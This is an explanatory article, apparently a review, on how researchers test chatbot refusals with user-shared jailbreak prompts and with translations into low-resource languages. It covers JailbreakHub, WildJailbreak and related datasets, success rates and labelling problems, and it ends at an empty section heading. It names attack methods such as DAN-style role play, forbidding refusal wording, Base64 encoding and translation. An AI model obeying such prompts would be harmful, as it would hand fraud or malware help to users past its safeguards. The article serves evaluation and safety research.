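# Community jailbreak prompts and low-resource languages as tests of chatbot refusals

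## What a refusal test measures and where its prompts come from

A refusal test measures how reliably an AI chatbot refuses forbidden requests, which are harmful questions or instructions that its developer doesn't allow it to answer. OpenAI, for example, publishes a usage policy that prohibits uses such as fraud and malware, and it trains its models to refuse such requests. The tester sends the chatbot a batch of forbidden requests, usually altered to make refusal less likely, and counts how many it answers.

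Since 2023, much of the material for these tests has come from two easily available sources. The first is jailbreak prompts that ordinary users write and share. A jailbreak prompt is a block of text added to a forbidden request to make a model answer it. The second source is translation tools, which can put the same request into a language that the model's developer may have paid little attention to.

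### How developers train refusals, and two ways they fail

During pretraining, a chat model learns from an enormous body of text and gains knowledge and some command of many languages. It learns to refuse later, from much less data. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, describe the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People judge sample answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and further training makes the chat model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. Before release, annotators try to get around the refusals, which is called red-teaming, and the company fixes the weaknesses they find with more training or with filters on the model's inputs and outputs.

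The model learns to refuse from examples in its safety training, not from a list of banned topics, so it refuses a new request only if that training generalizes to it. A plain English request for malware is probably similar to some of the examples, but the same request in Zulu, or buried in a page of role play, may not be.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two types of failure. In the first, which they called competing objectives, a prompt sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to avoid harm. The prompt might require the answer to open with an agreeable phrase, or forbid the usual wording of a refusal. On GPT-4, requiring an agreeable opening succeeded on 22% of requests, while a control version that required only a greeting succeeded on 6%. Forbidding refusal wording succeeded on 25%, and an inverted version of that instruction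 succeeded on none. Success therefore depended on the content of the instruction, not just on the presence of extra text. Most jailbreak prompts that users share exploit this weakness, typically by giving the model a role and detailed orders about how to play it.

The second type is mismatched generalization, where the model learned an ability in pretraining that its safety training didn't cover. Wei and colleagues' clearest case is Base64, a standard encoding that turns text into strings of letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 could read it, and answered 34% of forbidden requests in an attack built on that encoding, compared with 3% of the same requests in plain text. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, but it was hardly safer, since it could not make sense of the encoding and 91% of its replies were unclear. The failure therefore requires a model that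 can understand the request but hasn't been trained well enough to recognize it as forbidden.

Yong and colleagues explain the language gap in the same way. They say GPT-4 had learned enough of some low-resource languages to give harmful answers in them, while safety training concentrated on English. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) give the same explanation in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*.

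This explanation is plausible, but for languages it remains an inference. OpenAI does not disclose how much Zulu went into either stage of GPT-4's training, and Yong and colleagues write that they show how the attack gets through but not why. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that, with closed models, they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still described the causes as insufficiently understood and the two types as a prominent hypothesis. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) builds on the two types and attributes the second to safety training that uses relatively little data and overfits to its patterns.

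The two types can also be combined, as when someone puts a role-play prompt in front of a request in Swahili.

### From a list of requests to a success rate

Every refusal test starts from a list of forbidden requests, and these lists differ a good deal. Yong and colleagues took 520 instructions from AdvBench, an existing English collection. Deng and colleagues combined 15 prompts from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 with 300 from a red-teaming dataset released by Anthropic. For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 scenarios drawn from OpenAI's usage policy, then checked the questions by hand.

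Next the tester may add a jailbreak prompt to the request, translate it, or both. An in-the-wild prompt is one that ordinary users wrote and shared, rather than one researchers made for a study. A universal jailbreak is a reusable prompt with a slot for any forbidden request. The tester then sends the request to a model, preferably a snapshot (a dated, fixed version), because a company can change the model behind a product name at any time. The test can be one message (single-turn) or a conversation (multi-turn).

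Finally, a judge decides whether each answer counts as a success for the attacker. The judge can be a person, a list of telltale words, a classifier or another language model, and the choice can change the result. The categories also have to be defined. Yong and colleagues sorted answers by whether the model engaged with the request, refused it or produced something unclear. They counted it as a refusal if GPT-4 replied that it did not understand the language, and as unclear if it only translated the request back into English. Shen and colleagues counted a success only if the model answered the question itself rather than describing the topic in general terms.

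The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of tested requests for which the judge counts the attack as successful. Unclear answers stay in the total, so a model can get a low ASR because it doesn't understand the requests, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did with Base64. The baseline ASR is the success rate of the same requests in plain English with no jailbreak prompt.

Suppose a tester puts 100 forbidden requests into a jailbreak prompt and the model answers 60 of them. The attack success rate (ASR) is 60%, however many the model would have answered without the prompt. If it would have answered 2, the prompt got past refusals that were working. If it would have answered 55, the prompt added a net five answers, and the main finding is that the model answers most of these requests anyway. If it would have answered 70, the prompt made the model refuse more often.

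Shen and colleagues' results for an early 2023 snapshot of GPT-3.5 include all three cases. The model answered 0.7% of fraud questions asked alone and an average of 63.2% across the jailbreak prompts. For pornography, the rate rose from 76.7% to 83.8%. For political lobbying, it fell from 96.7% to 89.6%, partly because some prompts gave the model a role unrelated to writing campaign emails. OpenAI's policy disallowed the lobbying questions, but the model had evidently not learned to refuse them. Yong and colleagues' baseline on GPT-4, by comparison, was 0.96%, or 5 of 520 requests. Wei and colleagues used their low baseline to check that the models would normally refuse their requests.

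Confusion about what was done to the requests can mislead just as much. In *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, Marx and Dunaiski (2026) found low success rates for single translated messages and contrasted them with a rate of 83.49% for Swahili from Deng and colleagues' 2023 tests. But the 83.49% was for Swahili requests with an English jailbreak prompt attached. Translation alone had succeeded on 7.94% of requests with the same model. Marx and Dunaiski's own rate for Swahili was 13.0% on one newer model, DeepSeek-V3, so these two translation-only rates do not support the large fall that they describe.

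Some studies also report a combined rate, which counts a request as answered if any one of several versions gets through. If the 100 invented requests were translated into four languages and 20 were answered in each, the combined rate would be 20% if the same 20 requests succeeded every time and 80% if no request succeeded twice. This rate is a reasonable model of an attacker who keeps trying, but it is not directly comparable with a baseline that had one try. A fairer control would allow four different English wordings of each request. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) argues more generally that comparisons of ASRs often give no sound basis for calling one system safer or one attack stronger. It proposes that ASRs be compared only when it makes sense to compare the quantities behind them and each rate is a valid measurement of its quantity.

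### Which languages count as low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little text available for training, but studies use different thresholds. Deng and colleagues classify languages by their share of Common Crawl, an open archive of web pages that supplies much of the pretraining data for language models. Languages above 1% are high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% are medium-resource, and those below 0.1% are low-resource. Marx and Dunaiski use the same cut-off for low-resource languages. It groups Afrikaans, at 0.0095%, with isiXhosa, at 0.0007%, although Afrikaans has more than ten times the share.

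The shares are rough. According to the archive's statistics page on Hugging Face, they give the percentage of documents by primary language, as identified by software that covers 160 languages and processes only HTML pages. Languages outside those 160 have no share of their own. Common Crawl (2024) also acknowledges that its data have always leaned towards English. A language with a small share can therefore have many speakers. Bengali's share is below 0.1%, but Deng and colleagues put its native speakers at 285 million.

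Yong and colleagues instead start from *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion in the NLP World* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020), which sorts about 2,500 languages into six classes. Joshi and colleagues counted labelled datasets in two research catalogues and used Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for unlabelled text. Yong and colleagues treat the bottom three classes as low-resource, the next as mid-resource and the top two as high-resource. The two schemes agree on some languages but disagree on some very large ones.

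| Language | By share of Common Crawl | By Joshi and colleagues' classes, as Yong and colleagues group them |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | medium | high |
| Hindi | medium | high |
| Korean | medium | high |
| Thai | medium | mid |
| Bengali | low | mid |
| Afrikaans | low | mid |
| Swahili | low | low |
| Zulu | low | low |

Whether a language is labeled low-resource or medium-resource can change what a study appears to find. In Deng and colleagues' test of translated requests without a jailbreak prompt, the 2023 version of ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 14.9% of requests in low-resource languages and 11.3% in medium-resource ones, which fits the expected pattern. But each group has only three languages, and Bengali's rate of 28.3% greatly raises the low-resource average. If Bengali is moved to the medium-resource group, where Yong and colleagues would put it, the order reverses, with the remaining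 low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, averaging 8.3% and the medium-resource group 15.6%. For GPT-4, the low-resource average remains higher after the same change, at 8.9% against 6.3%.

Researchers also define "low-resource" in other ways. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) found that they base the term on four different things: social and political circumstances, human and digital resources, artifacts such as data and linguistic descriptions, and how much say speakers have in the technology built for their language. In *ABAQUS*, Massoud and Ahmadi (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of some 80,000 papers on language technology and found 1,073 languages described as low-resource, including some with a few hundred speakers and others with over a billion. They propose replacing classes with a continuous score from 0 to 100. Almost three quarters of the 8,168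 languages they scored are below 10, so even the low-resource languages in refusal tests mostly have more resources than the typical language, because the tests need languages that a translation service supports.

### Why testers use prompts and translations that anyone can get

With prompts from either source, the tester only has to type a message and read the reply. This requires no access to a model's internals, so the same test works on closed commercial models and open ones. By contrast, a well-known method from 2023 that searches for strings of text that defeat refusals needs access to the internals of at least one model and a lot of computing power.

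Cost is the other attraction. Shared jailbreak prompts are free. Yong and colleagues put the price of Google's translation service at two US cents per 1,000 characters, so at roughly a hundred characters apiece, the whole of AdvBench goes into another language for about a dollar. (Translating the answers back costs extra, and paying people to judge them costs a lot more.)

The prompts also resemble what people do, or at least could do without special skill. For their deliberate attacks, Deng and colleagues chose the prompt with the most votes on a jailbreak-sharing site, reasoning that a malicious user would search the web and do the same. They distinguish these attacks from accidental failures, in which someone asks a harmful question in their own language without trying to bypass safeguards, and the model answers because its refusals are weaker in that language. In their example, ChatGPT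 declined a question about hiding self-harm in English and Chinese, but its answers in Thai and Swahili tended to be unsafe.

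## Jailbreak prompts gathered from forums, prompt-sharing sites and chat logs

Researchers get in-the-wild prompts by collecting what users post for others to copy or by searching conversation logs for what people typed to a chatbot. JailbreakHub, the collection that Shen and colleagues built for *Do Anything Now*, consists of prompts posted from December 2022 to December 2023, roughly ChatGPT's first year. Several later studies reuse JailbreakHub, or an earlier release of 666 prompts, so its selection rules affect their results too.

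### How a prompt gets into JailbreakHub

Shen and colleagues drew on 14 sources. Three are Reddit forums, which they found by ranking forums on posts that mention ChatGPT: r/ChatGPT, which then had 2.3 million user accounts; r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, where people share prompts of every kind; and r/ChatGPTJailbreak, which had 13,500 accounts. Six are servers on Discord, a chat platform whose groups people join through invitation links. The researchers found these by searching a public directory for "ChatGPT" and checking the 20 largest servers for channels that collect prompts. Three are websites: AIPRM, a browser extension with a library of ready-made prompts; FlowGPT, where users post and tag prompts; and JailbreakChat, which listed only jailbreak prompts. The last two are existing datasets of users' prompts.

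In nearly every case, a prompt counts as a jailbreak prompt because a user called it one. On r/ChatGPT and r/ChatGPTPromptGenius, the researchers looked for posts labeled "Jailbreak" or "Bypass & Personas", and on Discord and FlowGPT they used similar tags. On AIPRM, they counted any prompt with the word "jailbreak" in its title, description or text. They counted everything on r/ChatGPTJailbreak and JailbreakChat. The two datasets were the only sources for which the researchers decided by reading the prompts themselves. They used software to extract prompts from forum posts in a standard format, then checked the extracted text by hand.

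| Platform | Sources | All prompts | Jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Existing datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |
| Total | 14 | 15,140 | 1,405 |

Jailbreak prompts make up 9.3% of the total, but this share depends on how many prompts came from each source, so it doesn't estimate how common jailbreaks are among the prompts people share. All 176 prompts that the researchers kept from r/ChatGPT are jailbreak prompts, compared with 405 of the 8,754 from FlowGPT and 25 of the 3,930 from AIPRM.

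Users can mislabel things, so Shen and colleagues drew 200 jailbreak prompts and 200 regular ones at random and had three people label each prompt independently. The three agreed almost perfectly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.925. This statistic corrects for the agreement that guessing would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the labellers used the two labels about equally often, chance agreement would be 0.5, and a kappa of 0.925 would mean that any two of them agreed on about 96% of the prompts.

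Shen and colleagues take this as support for the dataset's reliability. The support is weaker than it looks, because kappa measures the labellers' agreement with one another, not with the users' tags. If all three had rejected the same 50 tags and agreed on everything else, kappa would still have been 1. The researchers don't report how often the labellers agreed with the tags.

### Who posts the prompts, and how they spread

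Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted at least one jailbreak prompt, and 632 of those (79%) did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that amateurs do most of the sharing, and they note that commenters often discuss whether the prompts work at all. But 28 accounts kept revising and posting jailbreak prompts for more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active, on Discord, shared 36 across three servers in 250 days and quickly adapted them from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Because these figures count accounts, a person who posts under a different name on each platform could appear as several one-time posters.

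Many of the prompts are edited copies of one another. To group them, the researchers counted the single-character changes needed to turn each prompt into every other (the Levenshtein distance). They converted the distances into similarity scores and linked two prompts if their score passed 0.5. About 4,500 of the 986,000 possible pairs (0.457%) did. An algorithm then grouped prompts that had many links to one another and few to the rest, which gave 131 clusters. Three other algorithms gave 127, 130 and 140, so the count does not depend much on the choice of algorithm. The researchers set the 0.5 threshold after looking at the distribution of scores, and a different threshold could change the count more.

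Shen and colleagues call these clusters "jailbreak communities", a term from network analysis. The 131 communities are groups of similar texts, and the prompts came from 14 places. The term is easy to misread. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (2025), for instance, describes the data as collected from 131 jailbreak communities, as if they were places where people meet.

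About 91% of the clusters contain fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters spanned two sources, two accounts and 42 days, whereas the 11 largest spanned seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. The researchers suggest that effective prompts spread more widely because people pass on what works. This may explain part of the difference but probably not all of it, because in their tests on GPT-3.5, prompts from outside the large clusters succeeded almost as often.

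The most widespread of the large clusters descends from DAN, short for "do anything now", a prompt that has the chatbot play a character with no rules. It appeared on r/ChatGPTPromptGenius on January 8, 2023. Variants reached other forums and Discord about a month later, and the researchers found no new variants after October. Another large cluster combines several tricks, including a pretend developer mode and an instruction to make up an answer if the model doesn't know one. Its prompts average 934 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 426 for the DAN cluster. Prompts in other clusters set up a fictional world, require a second answer that contradicts the first, or state that the usual ethical rules don't apply to the conversation.

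Jailbreak prompts also grew longer over the year. They averaged 555 tokens, 1.5 times as many as regular prompts, and their length peaked in June, September and November 2023, the months when OpenAI updated ChatGPT. This is consistent with users adding text when a prompt stops working, but three coinciding months are weak evidence for it.

### The move to websites was a move to FlowGPT

Reddit and Discord supplied between 62% and 100% of the jailbreak prompts until August 2023, but websites supplied more than 75% from September. Shen and colleagues describe this as users shifting from online communities to sites that collect prompts. Earlier in the year, a new family of prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. By the autumn, new families were starting on the websites, where users packaged a prompt with a model as a kind of service,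 and Reddit and Discord were used more to promote them.

JailbreakHub's prompts from JailbreakChat end in May 2023 and those from AIPRM end in June, so every website prompt from September onwards came from FlowGPT. This suggests that the apparent general migration was the growth of one site, or at least of its "jailbreak" tag.

That tag may also have covered something different from what people posted on Reddit in the spring. Two of the 11 large clusters occur only on FlowGPT, and both appeared after May. Prompts in one of them ask for answers in a narrative style, and their typical words include "player", "char" and "rpg" (role-playing game). Shen and colleagues also mapped all the prompts by meaning and found most jailbreak prompts close to regular prompts about games, players and stories, which they note makes the two difficult to separate automatically. This overlap must also make it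 difficult for users to tag them consistently.

### What a second group of researchers found in the labels

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) rechecked JailbreakHub's jailbreak labels for *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, a study of how detectors lose accuracy as jailbreak prompts change. They needed universal jailbreaks, which can be used with any request, because they reasoned that people can reuse and share these, while a prompt written for one purpose takes more effort per use.

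After removing duplicates, they had 2,674 prompts. They excluded 1,036 single-purpose role-plays by keyword, then searched the rest for phrases common in universal jailbreaks. The search found 318 prompts, and 223 of them passed a manual check. They labelled the remaining 1,320 by hand, which added 643 universal jailbreaks without a request and 72 with one.

| Outcome | Prompts |
|---|---|
| Universal jailbreak without a request | 866 |
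| Universal jailbreak with a request | 72 |
| Single-purpose role-play, excluded by keyword | 1,036 |
| Matched a typical phrase but failed the manual check | 95 |
| Put in another category by hand | 605 |
| Total | 2,674 |

Only 35% of the prompts were universal jailbreaks. All 1,036 role-plays excluded by keyword came from FlowGPT. They are mostly long stories intended to get explicit content from models with weak safety training, and a question about malware would not fit naturally into them. The prompts that Piet and colleagues rejected by hand included other single-use jailbreaks, harmful requests with no jailbreak prompt around them, harmless or borderline texts, and instructions to the reader on how to use a prompt.

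This result and the kappa of 0.925 can both be right, though they seem to conflict, because the two groups applied different definitions. The three labellers for Shen and colleagues decided whether a prompt was a jailbreak prompt or a regular one, while Piet and colleagues decided whether it could be used with any request. A story that gets a chatbot to write pornography can count as a jailbreak prompt without being a universal jailbreak, and three people could agree on both points. Piet and colleagues call the labels inaccurate, and labelling a bare harmful request or a harmless text as a jailbreak prompt would be a mistake under either definition. But the role-plays, by far the largest group they excluded, may not be mislabelled. Piet and colleagues also acknowledge that JailbreakHub was not designed for training detectors.

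Refusal testers usually attach a new question to each prompt, which is how universal jailbreaks are meant to be used. But attaching a question to a single-purpose story creates a combination that no user wrote, and the model may refuse or go off topic because the two parts don't fit together. The character who would not write campaign emails, in the tests by Shen and colleagues, is probably an example.

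The two papers' totals are harder to reconcile than their judgements. Piet and colleagues started from 3,219 jailbreak prompts from Reddit, Discord, AIPRM and FlowGPT, after dropping anything from before late February 2023. Shen and colleagues count only 1,324 from those four platforms over the whole period. The 1,036 role-plays from FlowGPT alone are more than twice the 405 jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues list for that site. Removing duplicates and narrowing the dates can only make a collection smaller, so the two groups must have worked from different sets of files or counted different things as entries. Shen and colleagues planned to update JailbreakHub twice a year, so a later version might account for some of the gap, but this is a guess. The mismatch also means that the 35% can't safely be applied to the original 1,405.

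*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* has a smaller internal discrepancy. The two groups of universal jailbreaks add up to 938, but the text gives the yield as 900. The final dataset of about 3,900 jailbreaks fits the lower number, which may be rounded.

### Votes on JailbreakChat as a measure of popularity

The other 3,000 jailbreaks in that dataset come from JailbreakChat, the site where earlier researchers had looked for the prompt with the most votes. Anyone could submit a prompt, and it appeared on the site after a brief check. Logged-in users voted it up if it worked and down if it didn't, and could change their votes later. The page listed prompts by net votes (upvotes minus downvotes), highest first.

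Piet and colleagues recovered 188 copies of the site's data from the Internet Archive, dated from February 26 to December 27, 2023. They excluded multi-turn prompts and those without a marked slot for a request, which left 76 prompts. They used the votes to simulate which prompts people would have tried each day. For days without a copy, they estimated vote counts from the copies before and after.

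The simulation has two kinds of user. Novices choose a prompt with a probability proportional to its net votes, since a well-known prompt is easy to find. Experienced users follow trends, so their probability of choosing a prompt is proportional to how fast its net votes are rising. Negative values count as zero. There are ten choices a day, each equally likely to come from either kind of user.

On a day when the site has only two prompts, prompt A might have 300 net votes and be gaining one a day, while prompt B has 100 and is gaining nine. A novice would pick B 25% of the time and an experienced user 90% of the time. On average, B would make up 57.5% of that day's sample, although A has three times as many votes.

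This is a sensible way to represent prompts going in and out of fashion, but it assumes two kinds of user, split evenly, and nobody observed either the kinds or the split. Piet and colleagues describe the dataset as timestamped real user interactions, which is misleading for this part. Its 3,000 entries are 76 prompts repeated about 39 times each on average, and the researchers added a different harmful request from existing lists to each entry.

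Votes are an imperfect signal because they show that people approved of a prompt, not how many used it or what they asked. Ranking prompts by votes also gives the leaders more visitors and probably more votes. And an upvote stays in the total after OpenAI has trained its model to refuse the prompt, unless the voter comes back to change it. Piet and colleagues partly avoid this problem by letting experienced users respond to recent changes. But they date each prompt from the day it received the most net votes and ignore its earlier history, so their data can't show how a prompt spread before it became popular.

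### Searching real conversations for tactics

In *WILDTEAMING at Scale*, Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024) started from conversations instead of posts, using two public logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. According to *JailbreakHunter* (2024), which presents a tool for finding jailbreak prompts in such logs, LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations and WildChat has more than half a million.

To find the jailbreak attempts, Jiang and colleagues took single-turn conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged. They sent each user's message to Tulu2-7B, a small open model with light safety training, and kept the message if a classifier judged the model's answer harmful. They did this to remove plain harmful requests, which even this model would often refuse. About 16,850 messages remained.

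Jiang and colleagues read roughly 200 of these and defined 35 tactics, such as role play or supplying the opening words of the answer. GPT-4 then extracted the underlying request from every message in the set and listed the tactics used, and it could define new ones. It found 105,438 mentions of tactics, about six per message, which the researchers merged into 5,688 clusters of similar tactics. They describe some of these as previously undocumented, including opening the harmful content with a warning and disguising it as humour.

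These clusters are very different from the 131 in JailbreakHub. Shen and colleagues grouped whole prompts with similar wording, so each prompt belongs to at most one cluster. Jiang and colleagues grouped short descriptions of techniques, and one message can contribute to half a dozen clusters. The larger number doesn't mean the logs hold 43 times as many kinds of jailbreak prompt.

Jiang and colleagues compared the two sources directly by applying the same procedure to the early release of 666 prompts from *Do Anything Now*. They found 510 clusters of tactics in those prompts and concluded that real conversations contain the richest variety. But they had 25 times as many messages from the logs, and a larger sample will nearly always contain more distinct tactics. The posted prompts used slightly more tactics each, averaging 6.57 compared with 6.26. A fairer test would count the clusters in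 a random sample of 666 messages from the logs.

The filter also leaves out failed attempts and attempts that got past the moderation software, because it keeps a message only if the software flagged it and the message produced a harmful answer from Tulu2-7B. It excludes conversations in which a user gradually gets a harmful answer over several messages.

In the second half of the method, Jiang and colleagues pick several tactics at random and have a language model use them to rewrite a plain harmful request. Two filters remove rewrites that have drifted off topic or become harmless. They used this method to build WildJailbreak, a dataset of 262,000 prompts with answers, intended mainly for training. GPT-4 wrote 50,050 plain harmful requests and 50,050 plain harmless ones. A language model then combined the harmful ones with two to seven tactics each to produce roughly 83,000 disguised harmful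 requests. The dataset also includes 78,706 harmless prompts that look like jailbreak attempts, so that a model trained on it doesn't learn to refuse everything that looks suspicious.

Despite its name, WildJailbreak is synthetic. Its tactics come from users, but its prompts combine randomly drawn tactics in ways that people may never use. A success rate on WildJailbreak therefore doesn't measure how a model would respond to prompts that users actually share.

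### Prompts and users that the collections miss

Posted jailbreak prompts usually don't show what people wanted to ask. Of the 938 universal jailbreaks that Piet and colleagues identified, 866 had no request attached. Testers add their own requests, usually about serious harms. In the survey *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), many users who had tried to jailbreak chatbots said they wanted to explore the limits, be entertained or get information that the chatbot withheld. Very new and very long-standing users tried it more often than others. Of the 228 respondents who had tried, 168 were men and 60 were women.

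Conversation logs show people using jailbreak prompts, but only people who chose a public research service. According to *JailbreakHunter*, jailbreak attempts are typically more common there than on commercial platforms such as ChatGPT, because users are anonymous. Outsiders can't easily check this, since companies keep their users' conversations private. Even in the public logs, universal jailbreaks seem to be rare. Piet and colleagues used WildChat as their source of ordinary requests and found 54 jailbreaks among nearly 20,000 prompts. They inspected only the 1,200 prompts that another model had answered in a harmful-looking way, so the true number is probably somewhat higher.

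Some users also hide their prompts. One of the large clusters in JailbreakHub began on Discord and took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 to reach Reddit. In the comments, Shen and colleagues found users asking others not to post the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. They could see this cluster because it eventually leaked and because they had joined the right server. A prompt that stayed within a small private group would not be in the collection, and its users would have good reason to keep it private if it worked well.

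*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) found that jailbreak attempts in a large set of real conversations were no more complex than ordinary chats, even in communities devoted to jailbreaking. It infers that human ingenuity puts a practical limit on what users write, while granting that more sophisticated jailbreaks could exist. This inference is weakened by the possibility that users keep their best prompts private, since the visible prompts would then show a similar limit.

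Another gap is language, because Shen and colleagues searched for "ChatGPT" and relied on English tags such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass". They would have missed a Russian or Chinese forum with its own vocabulary, and none of the 14 sources is a forum specifically for speakers of a language other than English. JailbreakHub can't show whether people write and share jailbreak prompts in Bengali or Swahili, or whether those prompts resemble the English ones. Researchers who combine the two attacks therefore have to make an assumption, usually that the attacker would use an English prompt.

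### The communities and collections since 2023

JailbreakChat is no longer maintained, but archived copies remain. PiunikaWeb (2025) reported that r/ChatGPTJailbreak grew from 13,500 accounts to more than 229,000 before Reddit banned it in December 2025. In a notice on the page, Reddit cited a rule against interfering with the site's normal use. Some users guessed that the prompts threatened Reddit's data deals with AI companies, but Reddit did not give that reason in the notice. Around the same time, X announced terms, effective January 15, 2026, that forbid jailbreaking and prompt injection intended to override safety controls. PiunikaWeb calls this "what looks like a coordinated effort" by the major platforms but offers no evidence that they acted together.

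Many of the displaced users went to Discord, which was already important for sharing jailbreaks, and others moved their prompts to decentralized platforms. *PrompTrend* (2025), which describes a system for monitoring such communities, found that 42.9% of the jailbreaks it tracked had appeared first on Discord. If more of the sharing now happens on invitation-only servers, anyone who repeated Shen and colleagues' collection would probably miss more of it than they did.

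Meanwhile, the old prompts circulate in increasingly large collections. *SoK* (2025), a survey of research on attacks and defences, introduced JailbreakDB, which merges 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources. The database's source label can refer to a dataset, a collection of datasets or an attack method, so users can't always tell whether a person or a program wrote a prompt.

Some recent tests hardly use community prompts. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) uses 28 jailbreaks from academic papers, experts at the British and American AI safety institutes, and Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which invites outsiders to report weaknesses. Nineteen of them hide the request and the answer in a cipher, whereas the large clusters in JailbreakHub rely on role play and plain-language instructions.

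## Experiments with community jailbreak prompts

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 measured how often prompts from these forums and websites worked on the chatbots of the time. Average success rates ranged from about 20% to 87%, partly because the studies used different prompts, questions and definitions of success. These results are now out of date. *JailMeter* (2026) retested 11 jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that success rates generally fall on newer models.

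### The main experiment of Shen and colleagues

For the largest of the three studies, Shen and colleagues took five prompts from each of the 11 large clusters in JailbreakHub: the earliest, the latest, the one closest to all the others, and two chosen at random. They combined each of their 390 questions with each of the 55 prompts and sent every combination five times, because a chatbot can respond differently to the same message. This produced 107,250 answers per model (390 × 55 × 5).

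The researchers tested six models and measured each one's baseline. Three were commercial: the March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Google's PaLM 2. The others were the small open models ChatGLM, Dolly and Vicuna.

There were too many answers to read by hand, so the researchers used ChatGLM, one of the six tested models, as the judge. They showed it each question with its answer and asked it to say yes or no to whether the question had been answered. To check its judgments, they labelled 400 answers themselves. Without any examples, ChatGLM agreed with only 60.5% of their labels, because it said yes to almost every answer. With 15 labelled examples in its instructions, the most they tried, it agreed with 89.8%.

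At that setting, the judge labeled 92.4% of the real successes as successes, and 90.9% of the answers it labeled as successes were real ones. These figures imply that it also labeled about 14% of the failures as successes. The two kinds of error nearly cancel out, since the sample's success rate would be about 60% by the researchers' own labels and about 62% by the judge's, so the averages over all the prompts are probably close to correct.

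The success rates for individual prompts are less certain. If the judge had missed 7.6% of the successes for every prompt, no prompt could have scored above 92.4%, but the best scored 99.8%. The judge must therefore have missed a larger share of successes for some prompts than for others. *Comparison requires valid measurement* warns that such uneven errors can make equally effective attacks seem unequal.

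| Model | Baseline ASR | Average ASR of the 55 prompts | ASR of the best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% |
| PaLM 2 | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% |
| ChatGLM | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% |
| Dolly | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% |
| Vicuna | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% |

Dolly answered most of the questions without a jailbreak prompt, so the prompts had few refusals to overcome. The other models also answered enough questions without one that it matters which questions those were.

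### Where the prompts made a difference

The results for GPT-3.5 show this most clearly when sorted by baseline.

| Scenario | Baseline ASR | Average ASR with prompts | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.7% | 63.2% | +62.5 |
| Illegal activity | 5.3% | 51.7% | +46.4 |
| Malware | 8.7% | 64.0% | +55.3 |
| Physical harm | 11.3% | 60.3% | +49.0 |
| Hate speech | 13.3% | 58.7% | +45.4 |
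| Privacy violation | 13.3% | 60.0% | +46.7 |
| Government decisions | 34.7% | 70.6% | +35.9 |
| Economic harm | 54.7% | 75.0% | +20.3 |
| Health advice | 60.0% | 61.6% | +1.6 |
| Pornography | 76.7% | 83.8% | +7.1 |
| Legal advice | 78.0% | 77.9% | −0.1 |
| Financial advice | 80.0% | 74.6% | −5.4 |
| Political lobbying | 96.7% | 89.6% | −7.1 |

In the first six scenarios, the average rose from about 9% to 60%. In the other seven, it rose only from 69% to 76%, and most of that increase came from government decisions and economic harm. In the remaining five, the average was nearly the same without the prompts (78.3%) as with them (77.5%).

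The overall rise from 41.0% to 68.5% therefore depends on the mix of questions. The prompts made an answer nearly seven times as likely for fraud, malware and the other subjects in the first group. They did not make an answer more likely for the second group, requests for health, legal and financial advice, which includes ordinary questions such as how to divide savings between retirement accounts.

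The jailbreak prompts raised the average answer rate of Google's PaLM 2 by less than three points, but the effect differed between scenarios. The rate rose from 28% to 48% in the six scenarios at the top of the table and fell from 74% to 62% in the other seven. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 have the same overall average of 68.5%, but GPT-4 answered less often in the first six scenarios (55% compared with 60%) and more often in the other seven (80% compared with 76%).

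Shen and colleagues name political lobbying as the scenario most vulnerable to jailbreaking, with an average ASR of 85.5% across the six models, followed by legal advice at 79.4% and pornography at 76.1%. But the models answered slightly more often without a jailbreak prompt, with baselines averaging 93.0%, 80.0% and 76.8%, so this ranking mostly reflects what they would have answered anyway.

A prompt can keep the model from answering a question it would otherwise have answered, as happened with the character who would not write campaign emails. If a fifth of the prompts did this on every question and the rest always worked, the model would answer 80% of the time, even on questions that it never or always answers without a prompt. The GPT-3.5 results have a similar pattern. The baselines range from 0.7% to 96.7%, but the rates with the prompts range only from 51.7% to 89.6%.

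### The average prompt and the best one

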